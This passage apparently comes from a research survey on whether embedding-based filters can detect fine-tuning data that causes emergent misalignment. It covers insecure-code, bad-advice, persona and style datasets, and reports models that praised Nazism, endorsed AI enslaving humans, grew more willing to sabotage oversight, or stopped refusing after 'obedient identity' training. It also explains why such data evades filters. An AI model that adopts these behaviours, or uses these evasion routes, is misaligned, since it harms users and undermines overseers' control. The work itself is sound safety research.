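*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that in some models the training objective doesn't determine the cosine similarities.

Their case is matrix factorisation, a method that streaming services and shops use for recommendations. A matrix X records which users chose which items. The model approximates it by XABᵀ, where each row of XA is a user's vector, each row of B is an item's vector, and the predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of the two. One common training objective is to minimise

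‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where the second term keeps the numbers small and λ sets its weight. Now choose any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. This stretches or shrinks each coordinate of the user vectors and does the reverse to the item vectors. The product is unchanged, because

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

A and B enter the objective only through this product, so the new solution is as good as the old one and makes the same predictions. But the cosine similarities between items change. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their similarity is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of all item vectors and halving it in all user vectors preserves every prediction, but the item vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their similarity becomes (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Doubling the second coordinate instead would make it −0.6. Steck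 and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, some choice of D makes the similarity between any two different items 0.

The result applies to only some matrix factorisation objectives. Another common objective replaces λ‖ABᵀ‖² with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which penalises the user and item vectors separately. Rescaling changes this penalty, so the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosine similarity. Steck and colleagues add that even a unique similarity may not be a good measure of meaning. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

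One remedy they suggest is to train directly on cosine similarity, which developers of text encoders already do. Bouhsine replies to them that contrastive training scales each vector to length 1 before computing the loss. Stretching a coordinate then changes the cosine similarities and therefore the loss, so the stretch is no longer arbitrary. Scaling the vectors to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions.

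The objection still partly applies to text encoders, because their training loss constrains only the comparisons it includes. The basic loss compares queries with documents, whereas a filter might compare one response with another. Some developers, including those of the Qwen3 encoders, add comparisons between documents, but only to push unmatched ones apart. The loss also leaves the baseline similarity largely unconstrained. The objection applies fully to the activations of an ordinary language model, because its developers trained it to predict tokens, not to make cosine similarities meaningful.

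### Subtracting the mean, removing components and whitening

The simplest repair, called centring, is to compute the average vector of a large sample of texts and subtract it from every vector. This removes the shared part in the worked example. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) also removes the top principal components, the few directions with the most variance. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several repairs on word vectors from language models and got the best results from standardising, which means centring and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

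Whitening is more thorough. If m is the mean vector and the covariance matrix factors as C = UΛUᵀ, where U holds the principal directions and Λ the variance along each, then whitening replaces a vector e (written as a row) with

(e − m) U Λ^(−1/2).

Whitening transforms embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitens the embeddings it uses to choose fine-tuning data, a task similar to safety filtering.

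These repairs help plain language models. *SimCSE* reports that whitening raised BERT's average score on seven tests of agreement with human similarity ratings from 56.70 to 66.28 out of 100. Contrastive training without labels raised it to 76.25. In Parupudi's nine encoders with concentrated variance, removing the top ten components raised the average correlation with human labels from 0.324 to 0.417.

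The benefit is much less certain for encoders that already spread their vectors well. Removing the ten leading components from their embeddings lowered the correlation by 0.014, which suggests that those components carry useful information. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening made OpenAI's embeddings worse at judging similarity. It also lowered average classification accuracy for all eight models they tested. Accuracy fell from 84.45% to 77.29% with OpenAI's embeddings and from 81.45% to 66.24% with LLaMA's.

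Whitening shouldn't destroy information, because a developer can normally undo it exactly. It probably lowers accuracy because it gives directions containing mostly noise the same variance as informative ones, which makes learning from few examples harder. LLaMA's accuracy fell furthest, from 90.36% to 60.80%, on a dataset with 3,777 examples, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of its vectors. A developer with only a few thousand training examples would run the same risk.

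The effect of centring also depends on which texts are used to compute the mean. Subtracting the mean of general text removes what all texts share, while subtracting the mean of Python programs also removes much of what makes them Python programs, so the differences between them have more effect on cosine similarity. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) does something similar by grouping vectors into clusters and centring each cluster separately, which made BERT's and RoBERTa's spaces almost isotropic. Centring within a group of similar texts is probably more promising for a filter that has to compare insecure code with secure code, since topic would otherwise account for much of every score.

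### Useful anisotropy

Evenly spread, or isotropic, vectors aren't always desirable. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that isotropy conflicts mathematically with clustering. Tight clusters require small distances between texts with the same label, while isotropy in their analysis requires large distances between all texts. When they optimised vectors for four classification tasks, the clusters became tighter and IsoScore fell, with correlations between the two ranging from −0.81 to −0.98. An ideal encoder for a safety filter would put harmful examples in one cluster and harmless ones in another, so by this argument its vectors would be anisotropic.

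The instruction given to an encoder can change how evenly its embeddings spread across their dimensions. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) measured this evenness for gte-Qwen2 with IsoScore, where 1 is perfectly even. The score was 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity and 0.005 with instructions for classification. Even so, a classifier using only 2 of the 3,584 dimensions of the classification embeddings scored 76.34, slightly more than the 75.69 it scored using all 1,024 dimensions of embeddings from E5-large.

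Two other results support this. Rudman and Eickhoff varied the isotropy of three language models during fine-tuning, and less isotropic models tended to do better across nine tasks. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that contrastive training with labelled pairs made Llama models less isotropic, but these models still generally did best when probes tested what information their word vectors contained. However, these studies mostly measure what a trained classifier can do with the vectors. Unlike cosine similarity, a classifier can ignore a dominant coordinate or a large part that the vectors share.

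### Texts that are close to everything

Rankings can also go wrong because of hubs, which are texts that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, list the ten nearest neighbours of every text and count how many lists each text appears in. The average count is always ten, but when there are hubs, a few texts appear hundreds of times and many never appear.

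Like the bland text in the worked example, hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, where they are fairly close to everything. Hubness also grows with the number of dimensions, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). It can occur even when the baseline is low. Nielsen and Hansen found strong hubness with all-mpnet-base-v2 on a collection of newsgroup posts, although Parupudi's table gives all-mpnet-base an average similarity of only 0.016 for random pairs. Some of the largest hubs were posts with no visible text. Of 268 such posts, 10 were each among the nearest neighbours of more than 100 other posts, and 252 were not among the nearest neighbours of any.

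If a filter scores each example by its similarity to the nearest harmful reference, a reference that is a hub would give high scores to many harmless examples. A reference that is not the nearest neighbour of any example would not affect the scores, so the filter could miss the kind of harm it represents. If the filter uses the references' centroid instead, no single reference can give many harmless examples high scores, but a generic training example near the centre of the data may still score high.

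*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the repairs into centring and scaling. Scaling lowers the scores of texts that are close to everything, and it has worked better than centring in searches that match text with images. Nielsen and Hansen first reshaped each coordinate to follow a normal distribution and scaled the vectors to length 1. They then replaced each distance with the estimated probability that the two texts are each other's nearest neighbours. On the newsgroup posts, the skewness of the neighbour counts (0 when the counts are symmetric around their average) fell from 11.53 to 1.98, and the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 29.5% to 27.2%. On two other datasets the skewness started at only about 2, and the same steps hardly changed the error rate. So hubs can distort a ranking, but reducing them improved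 the classifier only modestly, even where hubs were common.

### What repairs can't add

All these repairs work only with the vectors the encoder has already produced. If two texts have identical vectors, as the prompts of the two file-copying programs do, the vectors will still be identical after centring, whitening or any correction for hubs.

When the vectors do differ slightly, these repairs can enlarge or shrink the difference. They don't use labels, so they can't single out the differences that matter for safety. For example, Moghadasi's sentiment direction in Qwen3-Embedding-4B accounts for 4.3% of the variance. Whitening would give every direction in that encoder's 2,560-dimensional space the same share, about 0.04%, so sentiment would probably affect cosine similarity less. Removing the top components could delete much of the sentiment information.

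A filter's failure with raw cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings lack the relevant information. The threshold may not suit the encoder's baseline, or a few coordinates or hubs may be distorting the ranking. A developer can easily check for all of these problems. If the filter still can't separate insecure programs from their secure counterparts after the developer fixes them, either the embeddings don't capture the difference or the distances give it too little weight. The developer needs labelled examples and a probe to find out which.

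## How different are misaligning datasets from their harmless controls?

A demanding test for an encoder is a pair of datasets that look alike but affect a model differently. Researchers who study emergent misalignment have built several such pairs, because they had to show that the misbehaviour came from the bad responses rather than the subject matter.

### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which the researchers first reported in February 2025. They took 6,000 requests for help with Python code from an earlier study and removed every mention of security. Each response consists only of code with a vulnerability, without a warning. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the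 time on new coding tasks, while the original model rarely did.

The fine-tuned model also misbehaved outside coding. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o as an LLM judge to grade each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence. Among the coherent answers, 20% of the fine-tuned model's were misaligned, compared with 0% of the original model's. Some answers included praise for Nazi ideology or claims that AIs should enslave humans.

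The misalignment rate depends heavily on the model, ranging from about 50% for GPT-4.1 to close to zero for weaker models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, had lower alignment scores after training on the same data. But when Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on the insecure code, the average misalignment rate on the eight questions was 0.00. In broader tests, the models did change somewhat, mainly by giving more discriminatory answers.

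### What the code controls change

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three kinds of control, including models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but weren't broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models typically still refused. This control helps distinguish a loss of refusals from broad misalignment, but it is of little use for evaluating encoders because its subject matter is so different from that of the insecure-code data.

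The secure-code control is much closer to its misaligning counterpart. Betley and colleagues describe it as a parallel dataset with vulnerability-free responses to all 6,000 prompts, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also say in *Conditional misalignment* that the two datasets have the same user prompts. Domingues and colleagues, however, report that the datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. The data are public, so anyone can check which account is right. If the prompts differ, a probe used to test an encoder could separate the datasets by some quirk of the prompts.

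The third control keeps the insecure responses but changes the prompts so that the user asks for vulnerable code and gives a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure coding. The wording of the request and the reason vary across examples. Models trained on this educational dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent, not just the content of its messages, causes the misalignment. Giving a user flawed code looks malicious if they asked for working code, but not if they requested the flaws for a course.

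Whether the educational dataset is a harmless control depends on the model and on how researchers ask the questions. Dubiński and colleagues later wrapped the eight questions in text about preparing materials for a class, to make them resemble the training prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o models trained on the educational data, the rate was 0.3%.

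### Bad advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, built closely matched pairs in eight other domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each domain and then, separately, a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. GPT-4o became misaligned when fine-tuned on any of the wrong sets, but not on any of the correct ones. The wrong advice had a stronger effect than the insecure code, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

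Bad medical advice can differ very little from good advice, as an example from the data that Li and colleagues used shows. A user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements affect eligibility to donate blood. The answer given is that either one immediately disqualifies the user, who should avoid both for at least six months. A correct answer would cover the same topics, probably in a similar tone.

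This medical dataset comes from another research group, which also made datasets of risky financial advice and of recommendations for extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, training on these three datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and the effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter model could reach 40% while 99% of its answers remained coherent, so a general breakdown of the model does not explain the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues' catalogue lists only bad responses for the financial and sports datasets, 6,000 in each. A developer who wants to test an encoder on finance could instead use the paired correct and incorrect answers from Wang and colleagues.

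Domingues and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of misaligning datasets with controls. They fine-tuned each of eight models on 13 misaligning datasets, 12 of which have controls with the same prompts but good responses. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves. The average was 0.233 for the misaligning datasets and −0.023 for the controls. In the matched pairs the prompts are the same, so the gap must come from the responses. Secure code, the only control without matched prompts, was also the only one to exceed 0.090 on any model. It scored 0.275 on Ministral-3-14B, so some of the apparent harm of insecure code on that model may come from training on code of any kind.

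### Numbers and reward hacks

Betley and colleagues also made a dataset of 14,927 number sequences by instructing GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and having it continue lists of numbers. They left the instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contain numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. As controls, the researchers used sequences that GPT-4o produced with no instruction or with an instruction to be helpful. Models trained on these showed little or no misalignment.

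In a reward hack, a model exploits a loophole in how its work is graded instead of doing the work well. One dataset contains about 1,000 examples of this on harmless tasks, and Betley and colleagues cite it as another cause of emergent misalignment. In such an example, a user might ask for a summary and mention that a program will count its keywords, and the response might string the keywords together and explain nothing. A matched control would answer the same request with a proper summary, but Domingues and colleagues list no matched responses for this dataset.

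The result may not extend to all reward hacking. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, though it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

### What a text encoder would probably detect

No one appears to have published a measurement of the distance between a misaligning dataset and its control in a text encoder's embedding space. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from how encoders handle negation, stance and vulnerable code.

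| Misaligning data and control | Same in both | Different | Likely result with a text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure and secure code | Kind of task, language, format | A few tokens or lines | Very close together |
| Insecure code with and without a teaching purpose | Responses | The request and its reason | Identical if the developer embeds only responses, separable if prompts are included |
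| Wrong and correct advice | Questions, topic, format | The claims made | Close together, further apart for absurd answers |
| "Evil" and ordinary numbers | Format | How often certain numbers occur | Close together, except where notorious numbers occur |
| Reward hacks and honest answers | Task and topic | Whether the response does the job | Depends on how crude the hack is |

For insecure code, the difference can be a single character. In one example from Li and colleagues, a program should accept only web addresses on a company's own domain, and it checks them against the pattern `https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com`. An unescaped dot matches any character, so the pattern also accepts evil-mycompany.com, which an attacker could register. Adding a backslash before the dot that precedes `mycompany` fixes this flaw. Training an encoder to match texts by subject does almost nothing to make it record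 that backslash.

The educational control has the same responses as the misaligning dataset, so embedding only the responses gives identical vectors. Embedding the prompts too would probably make the datasets easy to separate, since the educational prompts explicitly ask for vulnerable code and the misaligning dataset's prompts never mention security. But a filter that scores examples by their closeness to texts about hacking and vulnerabilities would probably rate the educational examples as more harmful, even though they misalign models less.

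A probe might detect wrong advice better than the small difference in content suggests, because it could learn traces of the instructions used to generate the answers. Wang and colleagues requested correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers with separate instructions, and the subtly wrong answers contain more technical detail than the obviously wrong ones. A probe that relied on such traces could fail on wrong advice from another source.

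*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) made a related comparison, using different data and changes in model weights instead of text embeddings. It fine-tuned six models on secure code and on insecure code. With ordinary fine-tuning, the two weight changes pointed in similar directions in all six models, which suggests that much of what the models learned was how to write that sort of code. If security is a small part of what a model learns from such data, it is probably also a small part of a general-purpose text embedding. Reddy and colleagues use gradients to test whether insecure-code examples resemble the harmful answers of the models trained on them.

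A small difference can still be clear for a whole dataset when it is nearly invisible in a single example. Take an invented case in which some direction in the embedding space reflects security. Insecure examples average 0.05 along it and secure ones −0.05, and both kinds vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the values follow a normal distribution, the AUC for single examples is

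Φ(0.1 / (0.5 × √2)) ≈ 0.56,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than chance. But the difference between the averages of two datasets with 6,000 examples each has a standard error of only 0.5 × √(2/6,000), or about 0.009, so the gap of 0.1 is 11 standard errors wide. A developer could tell that the two datasets differ and still be unable to pick out the bad examples in a mixture of them. A clear gap between two centroids is therefore poor evidence that a filter will work.

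### Mixing bad data with good data

Real training data would seldom be entirely bad, so a filter would normally have to find bad examples mixed with good ones. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% of the data to produce even a mild effect.

Two other findings suggest that keeping bad data below these thresholds is not enough. Wang and colleagues found that with only 5% bad data, a feature linked to misalignment (described below) became more active in the model's activations, although its answers still scored 0% for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than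 0.4% of the time. But when they told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% for 20% insecure code, and models trained on just 5% also showed some misalignment.

A filter with an AUC of 0.56 would barely reduce the share of insecure examples. Continuing the invented example, suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are insecure and the filter removes the 2,000 with the worst scores. It would remove about 500 insecure examples and leave 1,500 among the remaining 8,000, so the insecure share would fall from 20% to 19%.

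Harmful data can also be easy to filter because of its topic. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contains a poisonous ingredient and every other dish is safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It sometimes gave them when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, for example in 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. An encoder should easily separate the fish recipes from the others, so a filter that uses a few poisonous recipes as references would probably remove all the harmful data. If the dataset also contained safe fish recipes, the filter would probably remove many of those too.

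Fine-tuning on good data can also reverse misalignment after it appears. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. In a similar experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 10,000 helpful conversations had nearly the same effect on the standard questions, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when it had to answer as a Python string. So the harm from an insecure example depends partly on what else the developer trains on and in what order, and the example's text embedding contains no information about either.

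### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on characters, or personas. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious persona because doing so makes bad advice more likely. The persona also affects the model's other behaviour, so the model starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

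To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Then they added the directions of the 1,000 most promising features to the model's activations, one at a time, to see which changed its behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The increase in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm.

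This still leaves open why a model doesn't learn to give bad advice on only one subject. Reddy and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that training finds general misalignment more easily than misbehaviour confined to one task. The general solution fits the data with a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions on ordinary text. Evidence from Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score contains far less information than a written response, so they suggest that the model already had a representation of misalignment that training could easily strengthen.

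Li and colleagues dispute that all these datasets misalign models through one shared direction. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. The difference between code and conversation may partly explain the low similarity, since rewriting a dataset from one format to the other changes how much it misaligns a model, but it wouldn't easily explain why removing the direction increased misalignment. The persona account is therefore better supported for bad advice than for insecure code, although Wang and colleagues found the toxic-persona feature active in their code models.

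If the persona account is right, the relevant property of an example is the sort of speaker who would give that response to that request. Closeness in an encoder's space would be unlikely to reflect this property, because responses on unrelated subjects can share it and nearly identical programs can differ in it.

### What a careful reader would notice

The harm in these datasets can still be visible in the text. Many of the obviously wrong answers that Wang and colleagues generated are cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of which training examples contribute most to emergent misalignment, reports that the safety classifier WildGuard labelled all of its bad-advice examples as harmful. Insecure code can also be inspected, and Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether generated code was secure. An LLM judge that reads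 each prompt with its response might therefore catch most of the examples that a similarity filter misses.

This objection is largely right for bad advice, because those datasets defeat a filter that relies on topic but not every check on content. WildGuard's perfect record doesn't on its own show that it can tell bad advice from good, since a classifier that called everything harmful would do as well. It would also have to label correct answers to the same questions as harmless. Subtle errors require a judge that knows the subject, and they misalign models at least as much as crude ones. The educational dataset requires a judge to consider the user's reason for wanting the code as well as the code itself. A judge could object to number sequences that contain 666 or 911, but it would have little basis for objecting to sequences without such numbers.

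## Can persona, style or format alone change a model's values?

An LLM judge can flag bad advice or insecure code because something in the text is wrong. It has less evidence when every answer is harmless and only the persona, style or format is unusual. Persona is the character that the responses imply, such as a flatterer. Style is the tone and wording, such as warmth or swearing. Format is the kind of document, such as a chat or a Python function.

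An embedding-based filter could fail on such data in two ways. The encoder might give the altered texts almost the same vectors as the originals, so that no threshold could separate them. Or it might give them clearly different vectors that are still far from those of the harmful references. In the second case, a developer who already knew that the altered data were dangerous could add some of them to the references, but could not learn of the danger from the vectors alone.

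We also need to distinguish a change in the model's tone from a change in its values. A model that swears after training on profane text has learned to write like that text. Its values have changed only if it also recommends or does different things.

### New characters

An early experiment on persona tested refusals more than values. In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model is given a new identity defined by obedience and carries out harmless requests. They contain no toxic vocabulary, and neither OpenAI's moderation system nor a GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 87.3% of harmful requests with responses that received the worst possible harm score, up from 0%. The rate for Llama-2-7B reached 72.1%.

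The original models mostly resisted the same identity when they were given it only as an instruction, so the training was necessary. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the identity. The training conversations also teach the model to begin its answers by agreeing, and the researchers tested it with the same instruction and form of request as in training. Either of these could account for much of the result.

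A text encoder would almost certainly detect this change, because few ordinary training examples discuss the assistant's own name and its duty to obey. How close the fine-tuning examples would be to harmful data depends on which harmful texts they are compared with. They have little in common with questions about illegal activities, like those He and colleagues used, but would be much closer to known attempts to talk a model into playing an unrestricted character.

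Later work used data that only hint at a character. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact is harmless and doesn't identify Hitler uniquely, but training on them changed the model's values. The model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

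An encoder would probably place each of these facts near others on the same subject, so a taste for Wagner would lie near other tastes in music. The embedding might retain a faint association between Wagner and Hitler, since many texts mention both, but the same would be true of any opera lover's answers. The persona follows from the combination of facts, which a filter that scores examples one at a time never uses. The centroid wouldn't help much either, because the average of 90 vectors about food, music and family would probably resemble the average for any other person's biography.

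The same paper describes a milder case, in which a model trained to give outdated names for bird species behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Assuming a different period is not in itself a change of values, although a 19th-century character could bring that century's moral views with it. The natural control for testing an encoder would be the same birds under their modern names. Old names are rare words, so a probe could probably learn to detect them, but the nearest neighbours of both versions would be texts about birds.

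### Training on character traits

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the users' questions fixed and changed the character who answers them. They took questions about health, careers and car maintenance from Wang and colleagues. In each domain, GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers as each of three characters: an evil assistant, a sycophantic one that flatters the user, and a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers and, for comparison, on ordinary incorrect advice.

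Models trained on the evil answers scored much higher for misalignment than models trained on incorrect advice, which scored near zero. Training on the evil answers barely changed results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered them. Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes from a shift in character rather than corrupted knowledge.

The comparison doesn't quite support this. The instruction for the evil answers was to show overt malice and focus on causing suffering, so they differ from the incorrect advice in content as well as character. Incorrect advice may also have scored near zero because the judge was strict, counting only clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or plainly unethical acts. In other experiments, bad advice did misalign models.

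The flattering and hallucinating characters are more informative because neither is instructed to be malicious. Models trained on these characters' answers showed the trait in other domains too, more strongly than the evil models showed theirs. That alone is a change of manner, or at most of honesty. Su and colleagues also gave the models 100 harmful requests, framed to suit each character. The original models complied with none of the requests framed for the flatterer, but after training on flattery, Llama complied with 56% and Qwen with 45%. For the hallucinating character, compliance rose from 0% to 72% for Llama and 81% for Qwen. These results lack a comparison with models fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the character.

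An encoder would represent these three datasets very differently. Openly malicious health advice would lie close to other malicious text, so a filter would probably catch much of it. Flattery should also be easy to detect because it adds compliments to nearly every answer, but its nearest neighbours would be other compliments rather than malicious text. Confident fabrication is the hardest to detect because an invented claim about car brakes shares its subject and most of its vocabulary with a true one.

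Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on bad data simply gives a model an evil character. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models only instructed to act evil. The fine-tuned models' misbehaviour was concentrated on questions closer to the training data, while the instructed models' misbehaviour followed a different pattern. The character a dataset implies may therefore be only part of the explanation.

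### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) started with models that were already misaligned and had been trained on data as different as medical disinformation, lies and reward hacks. When asked open questions about art, music or atmosphere, these models tended to prefer things that most people dislike, and they were far more willing than ordinary models to state a preference.

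Woodruff then tried the reverse and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on answers that express unpopular tastes. In one example, a user asks the assistant what kind of music it likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' standard questions 15.9% of the time.

The control dataset expresses popular tastes in the same contexts and just as strongly, and it caused notably less misalignment. Woodruff also varied the length of the answers and how strongly they stated the preference. Unpopular tastes still misaligned the model when the answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-32B. The misalignment therefore comes more from what the assistant likes than from how it says so. Strictly speaking, the experiment tests content rather than style, though the content is harmless.

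One possible reason a taste for bad music would affect a model's values is that people often profess such tastes to provoke others. Commenters on Woodruff's post suggested testing this with data in which the assistant admits its tastes with embarrassment, or in which the user asks for an unpopular opinion, so that giving one is helpful. If provocation is the cause, both versions should misalign a model less. Another commenter wondered whether the model had learned to say unpopular things in general, including evil ones.

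An encoder would capture the fact that an answer mentions a recorder. It would be much less likely to group the answers by the popularity of the things they mention, because recorder solos and an unpopular style of architecture have no topic in common. A probe could learn which things are unpopular from enough labelled examples, though it might only memorise a list. An answer about recorder solos would lie near other remarks about music and far from any reference text about crime or violence, so a filter would have no basis for removing it.

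### Swearing

Profanity is closer to pure style. *megasilverfist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous researcher, reports that profanity can cause emergent misalignment, but that the details of the misalignment differ in kind from those in other misaligned models. A language model answered requests for information about random Wikipedia topics, and another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two models then checked the rewritten answers and rejected any with other problems, such as hostility towards the reader, which left about 2,000 examples. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers and another on the profane ones.

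The model trained on profanity also swore in reply to unrelated questions, which shows only that it had learned the tone. To look for a change of values, megasilverfist read the 75 answers that an LLM judge had rated worst and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 more that were selfish. The model trained on ordinary answers gave no malicious ones. Some change of values therefore seems to have come with the swearing, but the judge had marked down many answers that were merely rude, which made the change look much larger than it was. These counts are one person's reading of a few answers from one small model.

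*we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* raises a similar doubt about Qwen3-4B. The model appeared misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets, but no longer appeared so once people read its answers.

In later work, megasilverfist compared the directions in which different datasets had shifted the models' activations and found at least two clusters. This fits the impression that a model trained on profanity takes on the character of someone who swears a lot rather than that of a villain.

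An encoder would probably register swearing this frequent, but the examples' similarity to harmful references would depend on how those references are worded. Rude but accurate answers about geography could score high against threats and insults, which often contain swear words, but wouldn't against politely worded plans for a fraud.

### Warmth

In the best-controlled experiment on tone, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025) collected 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations with language models. They rewrote each reply to sound warmer without changing its content, then fine-tuned five models on the results, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o.

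Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness.

To isolate the tone, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning on rewritten replies is not enough to cause the errors. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but their error rates still showed an increase of 6.99 points after adjusting for length. The warmer replies may have softened some of the original claims, which would mean that the content changed slightly too.

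A model that agrees with a sad user's false belief has changed in more than tone, because it now gives comfort some priority over accuracy. But this is very different from emergent misalignment. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and agreeing with people is a fairly natural extension of being nice to them.

An encoder trained on meaning would place the warm and cold versions of a reply close together, with a small difference from the added sympathy, while one trained on style would separate them more easily. Neither would be likely to place the warm replies near a harmful reference, because their closest neighbours would be other kind messages. Even a human reader who knew about emergent misalignment would probably not suspect the warm replies.

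### Harmful requests in a familiar style

Fine-tuning on data in a particular style can also weaken refusals, most of all for requests in that same style. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) reduced 1,000 harmless instructions to their core and then made versions that ask for a list or a poem. They had GPT-4o answer every version, fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set, and tested each copy on 2,134 harmful requests in the same range of styles.

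All the training sets made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, but compliance rose sharply when the request matched the style of the training data. Mixing in plain instructions largely prevented the increase. It made little difference whether the words asking for a list or poem came at the beginning or the end.

Xiao and colleagues then trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six styles. The table gives the percentage-point change in compliance with harmful requests in the training style.

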